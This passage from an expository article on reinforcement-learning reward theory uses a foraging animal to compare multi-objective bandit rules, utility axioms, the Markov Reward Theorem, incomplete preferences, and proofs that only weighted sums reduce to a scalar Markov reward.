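Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, also consider a stricter measure, which counts every choice of a dominated arm, however small its gap. This would count against the sleeping animal, but not the one that forages forever. They want the learner to identify all the Pareto-optimal arms, not just one, because someone may later need an arm that does reasonably well on every kind of reward. For example, of three arms that give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), only the last gives at least 0.3 of each. An animal that knew all these options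 would still need a rule for balancing its needs.

### Priorities and targets

The simplest balancing rule ranks the objectives. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019), one arm beats another if it has the higher average on the first objective where the two differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter where they differ. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) gives the example of an arm with rewards (5, 5, 2), which beats one with rewards (5, 4, 8) despite being much worse on the third objective. Hüyük and Tekin mention radiotherapy, where covering the tumour takes priority over sparing nearby organs. The rule needs no exchange rate between objectives because it compares arms on one objective at a time.

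Learning under this rule is difficult because the second objective matters only between arms that tie on the first, and no number of pulls can prove that two averages are exactly equal. Hüyük and Tekin's general method therefore accepts near-ties, and its regret over T pulls grows roughly as T^(2/3). If the learner knows the best arm's average payoffs in advance, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays.

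The three activities each provide a different amount of food, so an animal that always puts food first will forage forever, and one that always puts water first will drink forever. A thirsty animal may well put water first, but only until it has drunk enough.

Hüyük and Tekin also consider targets. An arm is satisfactory if its average reaches the target on every objective, and otherwise each round adds the shortfall:

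shortfall on an objective = target − the arm's average, or 0 if the average reaches the target

With targets of 0.8 for both food and water, only wet leaves are satisfactory. Foraging misses the water target by 0.8 per round, so this rule does detect a neglected need. But like the satisfaction level described earlier, the targets don't depend on how much the animal has already had.

### Alternating beats grazing

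If the animal alternates between foraging and drinking, its average intake per round is

((2, 0) + (0, 2)) / 2 = (1, 1)

which is more food and more water than the 0.9 of each that it gets from wet leaves. The alternation need not be exact. Any mixture in which foraging takes up between 45% and 55% of the rounds supplies at least as much of both.

With several rewards, the best course may be to switch between arms, none of which is satisfactory alone. This can't happen with a single fixed reward, because a mixture of arms never yields more on average than the best of them. Davoodi and Maghsudi use an almost identical example, and call a Pareto-optimal arm "efficient" only if no mixture of other arms does at least as well on every objective. Grazing on wet leaves is Pareto-optimal but not efficient, so no weighted sum of the rewards would select it, because either foraging or drinking always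 scores higher.

Rules that evaluate each arm separately don't account for this. Hüyük and Tekin assume that at least one arm is satisfactory, but if the targets for food and water are both 1, no single activity is, even though alternating meets both targets. Guan and Xu's fairness measure has the same weakness. It penalizes the alternating animal by 0.9 in every round, because each activity the animal chooses supplies nothing for one need, while wet leaves supply 0.9 for both.

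Davoodi and Maghsudi's own definition of regret compares the learner's total with that of each efficient arm on every objective. An animal that always forages gets 2 fewer units of water per round than one that always drinks, so its regret grows quickly. But no animal can get as much food as one that always forages and as much water as one that always drinks. Their full definition therefore lets the learner choose a set of arms in each round. This could suit a shop that displays several products at once, but not an animal that has to do one thing at a time.

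### Scoring the average

Alternating between arms looks good only if the balancing rule applies to the animal's average intake, not to each round separately. Two lines of work apply the rule to the average.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, use the generalised Gini index, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. They state it for costs. To turn the animal's rewards into costs, halve them and subtract the results from 1, so that foraging costs 0 on food and 1 on water. The index is

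G = w₁ × largest cost + w₂ × second-largest cost + …

where the weights get smaller from left to right, and lower scores are better. Because the largest cost always gets the largest weight, moving some cost from a worse-off objective to a better-off one improves the score. Among options with the same total cost, the best is the one that spreads it equally.

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, allow any concave function of the average reward vector, provided it has no infinitely steep slopes. A function is concave if a mixture never scores less than the average of the scores of its parts. Diminishing returns produce such functions. One example is

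f = ln(1 + average food) + ln(1 + average water)

The following table uses this function, Gini weights of 1 and ½, and a target of 1 each for food and water, with the two shortfalls added.

| Rule | Forage only | Wet leaves only | Alternate, scored round by round | Alternate, scored on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.825 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic function (higher is better) | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
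| Shortfall from targets (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under all three rules, alternating is the best policy when the rule is applied to the average payoff, but it is no better than foraging forever when the rule is applied to each round separately. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore warn that converting each payoff into its Gini score and then running an ordinary bandit algorithm will generally fail. Agrawal and Devanur's model can also require the average payoff to stay within a given region, such as at least 0.8 of food and 0.8 of water, so that targets apply to the whole course of behaviour rather than to single arms.

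The Gini index and the logarithmic function both still require an exchange rate between food and water. The Gini index sorts the costs, so someone must decide when a lack of food is larger than a lack of water. Adding two logarithms also fixes how much food makes up for a given loss of water, although the rate varies with how much of each the animal gets.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues' learner gives each arm a probability and gradually adjusts these probabilities to improve the Gini index of the expected average. It keeps a small chance of choosing every arm so that its estimates keep improving. The gap between its score and the best mixture's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In one experiment, the arms were ways of controlling the cells of an electric battery, and the learner had to balance 12 objectives concerning charge, temperature and ageing. It learned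 a mixture that did far better than any single arm.

This learner chooses arms based on its estimates of the rewards each one gives, not on the total it has received. Once those estimates are accurate, an animal that learns this way is no more likely to drink after repeatedly finding little water by chance.

One of Agrawal and Devanur's faster algorithms comes closer to responding to need. It builds on a standard technique called the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, the method uses the slopes of a function at the current point as weights and moves towards the option with the highest weighted sum. With the logarithmic function, the weight on food is 1 / (1 + average food) and the weight on water is 1 / (1 + average water). Suppose the animal has averaged 1.5 of food and 0.5 of water. The weights are then 0.4 on food and 0.67 on water, so foraging scores 0.8, wet leaves 0.96 and drinking 1.33.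 The animal drinks, and the weight on water falls as its average water intake rises. The exchange rate therefore depends on what the animal has already obtained, as it did in the hungry and thirsty columns of the first table.

However, a lifetime average does not depend on when the rewards arrive. An animal that foraged for a thousand rounds and then drank for a thousand would also average (1, 1), although it could die of thirst before it started drinking. After 10,000 well-balanced rounds, a hundred rounds without water would lower its average water reward only from 1 to 0.99. The models of satiation do keep track of recent activity, but they add up all the payoffs as one kind of reward.

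### Budgets that run out

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a model in which, as Agrawal and Devanur describe it, every pull gives a single reward and uses up some amount of each of several resources. The learner knows its budget for each resource but has to discover how much reward each arm gives and how much of each resource it uses. The game ends as soon as the learner exceeds any one of these budgets.

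Suppose the animal has 1,000 rounds and 600 units of stored water. Foraging yields 2 units of food and uses 1 unit of water per round, while grazing on wet leaves yields 0.9 units of food and uses no stored water. If the animal only forages, it runs out of water after 600 rounds, with 1,200 units of food. If it forages for 600 rounds and grazes for the other 400, it collects 1,560. Past consumption counts in full under the water budget, unlike under the lifetime average, because the water already used determines whether the animal can keep foraging.

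In this model food is a goal and water is a limit, which the animal conserves only because running out would cut off its supply of food. Silver and colleagues' squirrel is similar, since it has one reward and must do many things to keep receiving it. In the original model a budget can only shrink, so an animal would gain nothing by drinking. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) extends the model to budgets that the learner can refill, so drinking can be worthwhile even though it provides no food.

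## When can an agent's preferences be written as one reward?

The balancing rules for vector rewards start from numbers and produce a ranking. Bowling and colleagues instead started from an agent's preferences and worked out when some reward would reproduce them. They proved, in their Markov Reward Theorem, that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The theorem does not describe the mechanism that produces the preferences.

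The agent's preferences concern histories, which are finite sequences of steps. Each step consists of an observation and an action, such as seeing a stream and drinking from it. Because chance affects what happens, the agent compares probability distributions over histories, which economists call lotteries. By convention, A ≿ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

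Bowling and colleagues extend preferences over histories to policies by assuming that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice, but only one of several.

### Four axioms about risk

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms in the 1940s. Under completeness, the agent can compare any two lotteries:

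for all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A

One reward can represent an animal's preferences only if the animal can compare its options. It may prefer an afternoon of foraging to an afternoon with its group, prefer the reverse, or value them equally.

Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle:

if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C

If an animal likes foraging at least as much as drinking, and drinking at least as much as sleeping, then it must like foraging at least as much as sleeping.

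Independence means that a possibility common to two plans doesn't affect the choice between them. For every C, and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

Suppose the animal prefers foraging to drinking, and there is a 30% chance of a storm that would keep it in its burrow whatever it had planned. It must still prefer planning to forage over planning to drink.

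The fourth axiom, continuity, requires a break-even point:

if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1

Let A be a feast in an open meadow, B a small meal beside the burrow, and C death from a hawk. For some probability of death, going to the meadow must be exactly as good as staying near the burrow.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives every history a number and ranks lotteries by their average utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains how to construct u. The best outcome, here the feast, gets a utility of 1 and the worst, death, gets 0, though the choice of these two numbers is arbitrary. If the animal is indifferent between the small meal and a trip with a 95% chance of the feast and a 5% chance of death, the small meal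 has a utility of 0.95.

### Why four axioms are not enough

Utility scores a whole history, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues point out an easy conversion, in which the reward for step t after history h is the amount by which that step raises the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four axioms guarantee a scalar reward. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

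For example, suppose an animal's first meal of the day is worth 2, whether it eats nuts or berries. Its second meal is worth 2 if it switches foods, but only 1 if it eats the same food again. The reward for eating nuts is then 2 or 1, depending on what the animal ate earlier. Here the animal has to remember only one meal, but the four axioms don't limit how far back an agent must look. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain that the agent may value every history separately. With three activities and twenty rounds, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and each could need its own number.

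### The axiom about time

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence on the past. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t comes first and A follows. Each step has a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which sets a probability p = 1 / (1 + γ(t)). The axiom requires that, for all lotteries A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

This is easiest to follow when γ(t) = 1, which makes all the probabilities one half. Let t be an hour's rest, A an afternoon in the meadow and B an afternoon at the stream. On the left, a coin toss gives the animal either a rest followed by the meadow or the stream straight away. On the right, it gives either a rest followed by the stream or the meadow straight away. Both sides offer the same chances of the meadow, the stream and a rest. They differ only in which afternoon the rest delays, and the animal must be indifferent between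 them even if it much prefers the meadow.

In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If the meadow is worth 6, the stream 2, and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference of 4 shrinks to 2 when a rest comes first. That rest must shrink the difference between every pair of futures by the same factor.

The reward follows quickly from this equation. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Then, for any history h,

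u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Suppose foraging has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, resting has a reward of 0.5 and a factor of 0.8, and drinking has a reward of 1. Drinking alone is worth 1. Resting and then drinking is worth 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3, and foraging before both is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 3.17. With a reward and a discount factor for each of the three activities, six numbers are enough to compute the values of billions of histories.

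Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences that come from any such reward satisfy all five axioms. A discount factor of 1 for every step gives a plain total of the rewards, and a factor of 0 ends an episode because nothing afterwards counts. They also provide a procedure for recovering the rewards and discount factors from the preferences. It finds a step's discount factor by comparing doing the step once with doing it twice. If foraging once is worth 2 and foraging twice is worth 3.8, the factor is 3.8 / 2 − 1 = 0.9.

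Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a discount factor may have to vary from step to step. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Pitis gave the possible routes values that break no obvious rule of rationality. But if a model has one state per path and a fixed discount factor, and fits the best choices, it ranks two of the remaining routes in the wrong order. A fixed factor can always reproduce the best policy, but the errors elsewhere still matter for an agent that never finds that policy, and Pitis suspects no general-purpose agent does.

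Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then derived the same recursion from a simpler axiom, memorylessness:

t·A ≿ t·B if and only if A ≿ B

Under the memorylessness axiom, what has already happened must not change how the agent ranks what could happen next. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if discount factors can exceed 1.

The animal that likes variety breaks this rule, because it prefers berries after eating nuts and nuts after eating berries. In the recursion, nuts followed by berries has a value of 4, which requires a discount factor of 1, but nuts followed by nuts has a value of 3, which requires 0.5. Including the last meal in the animal's observations fixes this, because eating nuts after berries and eating nuts after nuts then count as different steps, with rewards of 2 and 1 respectively. Bowling and colleagues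 treat an earlier counterexample in the same way, in which an agent has two places and two actions, and accepts any policy that takes a different action in each place. No Markov reward can favour exactly those policies unless the state includes more information. So whether preferences satisfy the fifth axiom depends partly on how much of the past, or of the body's condition, each observation includes.

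### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Completeness has many critics. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). The economist Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that people fail to satisfy the axiom and have no clear duty to. He asked whether rationality demands "definite preference comparisons between all possible lotteries" (quoted in Lederman, 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

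Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a breakfast and a walk on the beach in the same units. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Food and water can be compared in an important respect, since both keep an animal alive, but it is harder to name one for company and knowledge.

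Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that someone who can't rank two such things may not be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman is choosing between an evening with friends and a public lecture, and neither seems better to her. If they were exactly equal to her, any improvement to one would settle the matter, so a free drink with her friends should make her choose them. But she may well remain undecided. She then prefers the evening with a drink (a⁺) to the evening without one (a), but doesn't rank either against the lecture (b).

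The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Chang thinks some of these options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Even then, the completeness axiom would fail, because it requires one option to be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other.

The argument doesn't rule out that the woman has an exact preference she doesn't know about, perhaps because she can't predict how much she would enjoy the lecture. Or her preferences may be vague, so that several complete rankings fit them equally well and nothing makes any one of them correct.

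It's hard to tell from her behaviour which explanation is right, since she has to spend the evening somehow. Lederman notes that the preferences people have in mind may be incomplete even when the preferences their choices reveal are complete. A tendency to stick with what one already has may be a clue, since economists have explained it by incomplete preferences. Someone who would keep either plan when offered the other, even with a small bonus for switching, behaves as if their preferences didn't rank the two. But someone who just dislikes changing plans behaves in much the same way.

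Hamidi and Deacon base their case against completeness on evolution. They describe open-ended evolution as continually producing new ways to live rather than approaching a single best design. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and no common scale ranks one above the other. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, is a pass-or-fail standard, and that such a standard allows no complete ordering.

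This conclusion does not follow. Completeness concerns one agent's preferences between outcomes, so it doesn't require a grasshopper to judge whether grass is a better organism. A pass-or-fail standard is also easy to write as a utility. If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the average utility of a lottery is the probability of survival, which ranks every pair of lotteries. The ranking contains many ties, which completeness allows.

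They also discuss theories in which patterns of activity in a single brain vary, compete and get copied, and they suggest that such a process could generate new reward functions within a lifetime. This idea is harder to reconcile with a single reward, because completeness requires preferences over every possible history, and an agent may have no preferences now about goals it will acquire but can't yet imagine.

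### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

The best-known defence of completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. Suppose the woman has arranged the evening with friends and a free drink. A trader offers her a ticket to the lecture instead. She doesn't prefer the evening to the lecture, so she may accept. The trader then offers to exchange the lecture for the evening with friends, without the drink. She doesn't prefer the lecture to that either, so she may accept again. She then has her original evening without the drink. The trader could repeat this for as long as she kept agreeing, making each option slightly worse in turn.

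Someone with complete and transitive preferences is safe from this. If she were exactly indifferent between the lecture and the plain evening, she would prefer the evening with a drink to the lecture, so she would refuse the first trade.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the woman's preferences don't require her to accept. An agent with circular preferences, one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has a positive reason to make each trade and would pay a little for it, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences is only permitted to trade. Critics answer that a theory of rational choice shouldn't even permit a sequence of choices that ends in a certain loss.

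She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. After exchanging the evening with a drink for the lecture, she would refuse the evening without a drink. But this rule makes her choices depend on the past. Another person with the same tastes and the same lecture ticket, who had never been offered the drink, could accept the trade she refuses.

Her choices also begin to look complete, because from then on she acts as if the lecture were better than the plain evening. But if the trader had made the offers in a different order, she might have acted on the opposite ranking, so no one could have predicted her behaviour from a utility function written down in advance. The money pump gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a good reason to remember its earlier choices, but not a reason to rank friends against lectures.

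### Several utilities that must agree

Without completeness, a single utility function can still respect every preference the agent has, as Aumann showed under fairly mild conditions. But a single number also ranks the options that the agent does not, so it hides the gaps. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a representation that preserves them. It uses a set of utility functions, and the agent finds A at least as good as B only if every function in the set agrees:

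A ≿ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set

McCarthy and colleagues found that independence and a form of continuity do not always guarantee that such a set exists, but they do whenever the possible outcomes can be listed one after another. Finite histories built from finitely many observations and actions can be listed this way, so the result covers the histories in the Markov Reward Theorem.

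For example, suppose the animal now uses both the hungry and thirsty weights from the first table at once, instead of switching between them.

| Course of action | Weights 0.75 food, 0.25 water | Weights 0.25 food, 0.75 water |
|---|---|---|
| Forage | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Forage in a slightly richer patch (2.1 units of food) | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| Drink | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Graze on wet leaves | 0.90 | 0.90 |
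| Alternate between foraging and drinking | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both columns rank the richer patch above ordinary foraging, but one ranks drinking above both and the other ranks it below both, which is the small-improvement pattern again. Both columns also rank alternating above grazing. If the two sets of weights were closer together, the animal's preferences would have fewer gaps. If one column put all the weight on food and the other put it all on water, only the Pareto comparisons used for vector rewards would remain.

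*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) also drops transitivity and continuity. Preferences that satisfy only independence still have a representation, in which the agent resembles a group made up of coalitions.

Lederman found that keeping independence while allowing gaps has an awkward consequence. An animal can prefer a coin toss between two trips to staying at home, even though it prefers neither trip to staying at home. For example, one trip might gain 4 units of food and lose 2 of water, and the other gain 4 of water and lose 2 of food. Under the two sets of weights in the table, the first trip scores 2.5 and −0.5, and the second scores −0.5 and 2.5. Staying at home scores 0 under both, so neither trip is preferred to it. But the coin toss scores 1 under both, so the animal prefers the toss.

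This breaks a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman keeps the principle and develops a theory without independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead uses the principle to argue against gaps, starting from comparisons between people's lives. It accepts that people who believe in incomparable options would most naturally reject Negative Dominance.

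The conflict is most troubling for a single toss, which leaves the animal short of either water or food. An animal that repeats the toss many times will end up with more of both, provided it survives the early losses. Preferring the toss therefore seems reasonable for activities that recur every day.

### Outcomes that nothing can offset

Some agents can compare any two options but refuse to trade certain things off, which violates continuity. As the mathematician Melvin Hausner described in 1954, such an agent still maximises an average utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order, where later numbers only break ties. The ranked objectives of a lexicographic bandit are compared in the same way.

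*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition under which utility is a list of two numbers. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The bad outcome gets the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility.

Suppose the bad outcome is death from the hawk, the feast in the meadow is worth 2, the meal beside the burrow is worth 0.5, and a trip to the meadow carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The trip scores (−0.001, 1.998) and staying scores (0, 0.5), so the animal stays. It would also stay if the risk were one in a billion. A scalar reward can only approximate this, using a large penalty for death. With a penalty of 10,000, the animal stays when the risk is 1 in 1,000 but goes to the meadow when it is 1 in 10,000.

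Over a sequence of steps, the reward in the recursion becomes a list and the discount factor a table of numbers. Under the safety condition, death cancels the value of earlier pleasures, so a meal worth 2 counts as only 1.8 if it is followed by a journey with a 10% chance of death.

Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that, with enough discounting, an agent of this kind has a policy that is best from every starting point, depends only on the current state and uses no randomness. Goals with a limit, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level, can lack such a policy because they may violate independence as well as continuity.

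Real animals do leave their burrows to eat. Staying has some risk too, since a fox could dig up the burrow, and the two risks will hardly ever be equal. An animal with these utilities would therefore always choose the safer option, and food would matter only as a way to avoid starving. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. Continuity seems a reasonable assumption for most biological needs.

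### Drives that discount at different rates

Drives that each satisfy all five axioms can still cause problems when combined. Suppose an animal's drive to relieve pain discounts by a factor of 0.5 per hour and its drive for food by 0.9. The animal adds the values from the two drives and can choose either 1 unit of pain relief or 0.8 units of food.

| When the benefit arrives | Pain relief | Food | Choice |
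|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0.8 | Relief |
| In one hour | 0.5 | 0.72 | Food |

Waiting an hour reverses the preference, which violates memorylessness. Relief leads food by 0.2 when the benefits are immediate but trails by 0.22 when they are an hour away. The fifth axiom would therefore require a discount factor of −1.1 for the hour, and a discount factor can't be negative. An animal that plans an hour ahead will choose food, then switch to relief when the benefits are about 23 minutes away.

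Preferences can also reverse with a single kind of reward. Bowling and colleagues mention people who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who prefer the $100 once it is available immediately. When an agent has several drives, its preferences can reverse even if each drive is consistent.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with a procrastinator. At each step the agent either works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20, slightly more than the 3.18 from playing twice and then working forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow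 it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the four options.

Pitis proved that no general way of combining the drives into a Markov reward avoids this kind of problem. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, and that what the agent wants today for tomorrow matches what it will want tomorrow. It also assumes that if two plans rank equally under every drive, the agent is indifferent between them, and that every drive has some influence on the combined preferences.

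If two plans differ only in how much pain relief they provide, only the pain drive distinguishes them, so an hour's delay must multiply the difference in their value by 0.5. If they differ only in food, the same delay must multiply the difference by 0.9. A Markov reward has only one discount factor for each step, so it cannot meet both requirements. If all the drives discounted at the same rate, a weighted sum would work.

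Real drives probably discount future rewards at different rates. Hungry volunteers in Skrynka and Vincent's study became much more impatient for food than for other rewards.

Pitis proposes letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each drive's weight by that drive's discount factor. The procrastinator's weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one step. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The reward is still a single number, but the state has to include one extra number for each drive.

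This makes the agent consistent by having it follow its first plan forever. After ten hours, the animal's weight on pain relief would have fallen to less than 0.3% of its weight on food. If the animal then stepped on a thorn, it would hardly bother to remove it, even though the thorn would hurt as much as at the start.

Pitis recognises the problem that preferences at the first moment determine all later ones, and suggests "historical discounting" as a compromise. At each step, the weights also move part of the way back to their usual values. In one test where the weights returned slowly, the procrastinator gradually came to value an occasional break. It played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every tenth step. Judged by its preferences at the start, this was worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and never again. When the weights returned to their usual values at every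 step, the agent played for the first five steps, which was worth only 2.635. An animal with a thorn in its foot can't wait 50 steps for its pain to matter again, but the faster the weights return, the more the animal behaves like the original procrastinator.

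## Which combinations of rewards cannot be reduced to one?

Silver and colleagues were right that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that such a combination does not always meet an agent's needs, and that weighted sums rule out some sensible trade-offs.

### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose the animal can choose only one activity before a long journey, so it can't even things out later by alternating. Food has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and water has a weight of 1 − w. The three activities score:

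- Forage: 2w
- Drink: 2(1 − w)
- Graze on wet leaves: 0.9w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9

Foraging scores at least 1 when w is 0.5 or more, and drinking scores more than 1 when w is less than 0.5. No weight selects grazing, although it is the only activity that provides both food and water. A max-min rule scores each activity by the need it meets least well. This rule selects grazing, which scores 0.9 while the other two score 0.

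On a graph of food against water, grazing lies below the straight line that joins foraging and drinking. *Scalar reward is not enough* points out that no weighted sum ranks such an option highest, even if it is Pareto-optimal.

This does not yet rule out every scalar reward, because a reward equal to the smaller of the two amounts would lead the animal to graze. Over two steps, however, that reward can leave the animal worse off. If it forages in the morning and drinks in the afternoon, it ends the day with 2 units each of food and water but earns a reward of 0 both times. Grazing twice earns a total reward of 1.8, so the animal grazes and ends the day with less of both.

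Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising a scalar. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that the scalar is the special case, because it is a list with only one reward. A method that works for lists of any length therefore also works for a scalar, but a method for scalars can't handle a longer list. This is formally correct, but it would matter little if people could always convert the list into a suitable scalar first.

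Separate rewards also help when priorities change. An animal that has learned how much food and water foraging yields can apply new weights to those amounts immediately. If it had learned only that foraging is worth 1.5 when it is hungry, it couldn't work out what foraging would be worth when it is thirsty.

### Why only weighted sums survive

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a scalar Markov reward can capture an objective defined over k rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can capture it too. An objective here is a rule that ranks all policies, including those that choose actions at random, by J₁ to J_k, the policy's expected discounted totals of each reward. A scalar reward captures the objective if it ranks every policy in the same order, without any change to the states, actions, transition probabilities or discount factor.

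The proof has four steps:

1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. A policy's expected total of any reward is then a sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.
2. Suppose a scalar reward R captures the objective. Two policies with the same J₁ to J_k must tie, because the objective depends on nothing else. They must therefore have the same expected total of R.
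3. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid region. From a point inside it, a small enough step in any direction within the region's flat space reaches the visit counts of another policy. So any change in visits that leaves J₁ to J_k the same must also leave the total of R the same.
4. A linear quantity that stays constant whenever k other linear quantities do is a weighted sum of those k, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking.

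The weights can be negative. In the single choice above, a reward of 1 for grazing and 0 for anything else is the same as

10 − 5 × food − 5 × water

This reward selects grazing, the intended activity, but only by penalising food and water, so it gets the rest of the ranking wrong. For example, it ranks a coin toss between foraging and drinking below grazing, even though the coin toss gives an average of 1 unit each of food and water and grazing gives only 0.9.

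Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Harsanyi showed that if the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Here, an animal's drives correspond to the members. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every possible lottery over them, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem allows infinitely many sequences of events and needs only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

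If the state is fixed and the whole ranking matters, then, weighted combinations are the only ones that a scalar can represent.

### Four rules that are not weighted sums

As an animal gradually shifts from one activity to another, any weighted sum of its average rewards changes in a straight line, so the sum is highest at one end of the shift unless it stays constant. The following table applies four rules to an animal that makes one random choice between foraging and drinking. The targets are 0.8 of food and 0.8 of water. Under the constrained rule, more food is better until food reaches 0.8, and then the goal is as much water as possible.

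| Chance of foraging | Average food | Average water | Max-min score | Targets met | Rank under the constrained rule | Rank if food comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The best policy under the max-min score, the number of targets met or the constrained ranking lies between the extremes, so none of these rules is a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate proved that such rules cannot be reduced to a single reward except in trivial cases. Max-min can be reduced only if the same need is always the worst supplied, and counting targets only if every policy meets the same targets. The constrained rule can be reduced if every policy reaches the required level, if none exceeds it, or if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

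A single reward generally can't represent the lexicographic rule, which puts food first and uses water to break ties. The table doesn't show this problem because no two rows tie on food. A single reward that never contradicts the food ranking must rank policies exactly as food does, so it can't break ties. Any weight on water large enough to break them will also override some small difference in food. The exceptions are again trivial, such as when water ranks policies in the same order as food or in exactly the opposite order.

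Silver and colleagues also said that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities. A cautious agent might prefer 5 units of food for certain to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble gives 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the logarithm of the total. Skalse and Abate proved that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total equal to the logarithm of another reward's total for every possible sequence of steps. The only transformations a Markov reward can reproduce are multiplying the total by a positive number and adding a constant.

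The value of a tenth meal then depends on the nine before it, but a Markov reward doesn't include that history. An exception is an environment shaped like a branching tree, where only one route leads to each state, so everything that has happened can be worked out from the current state.

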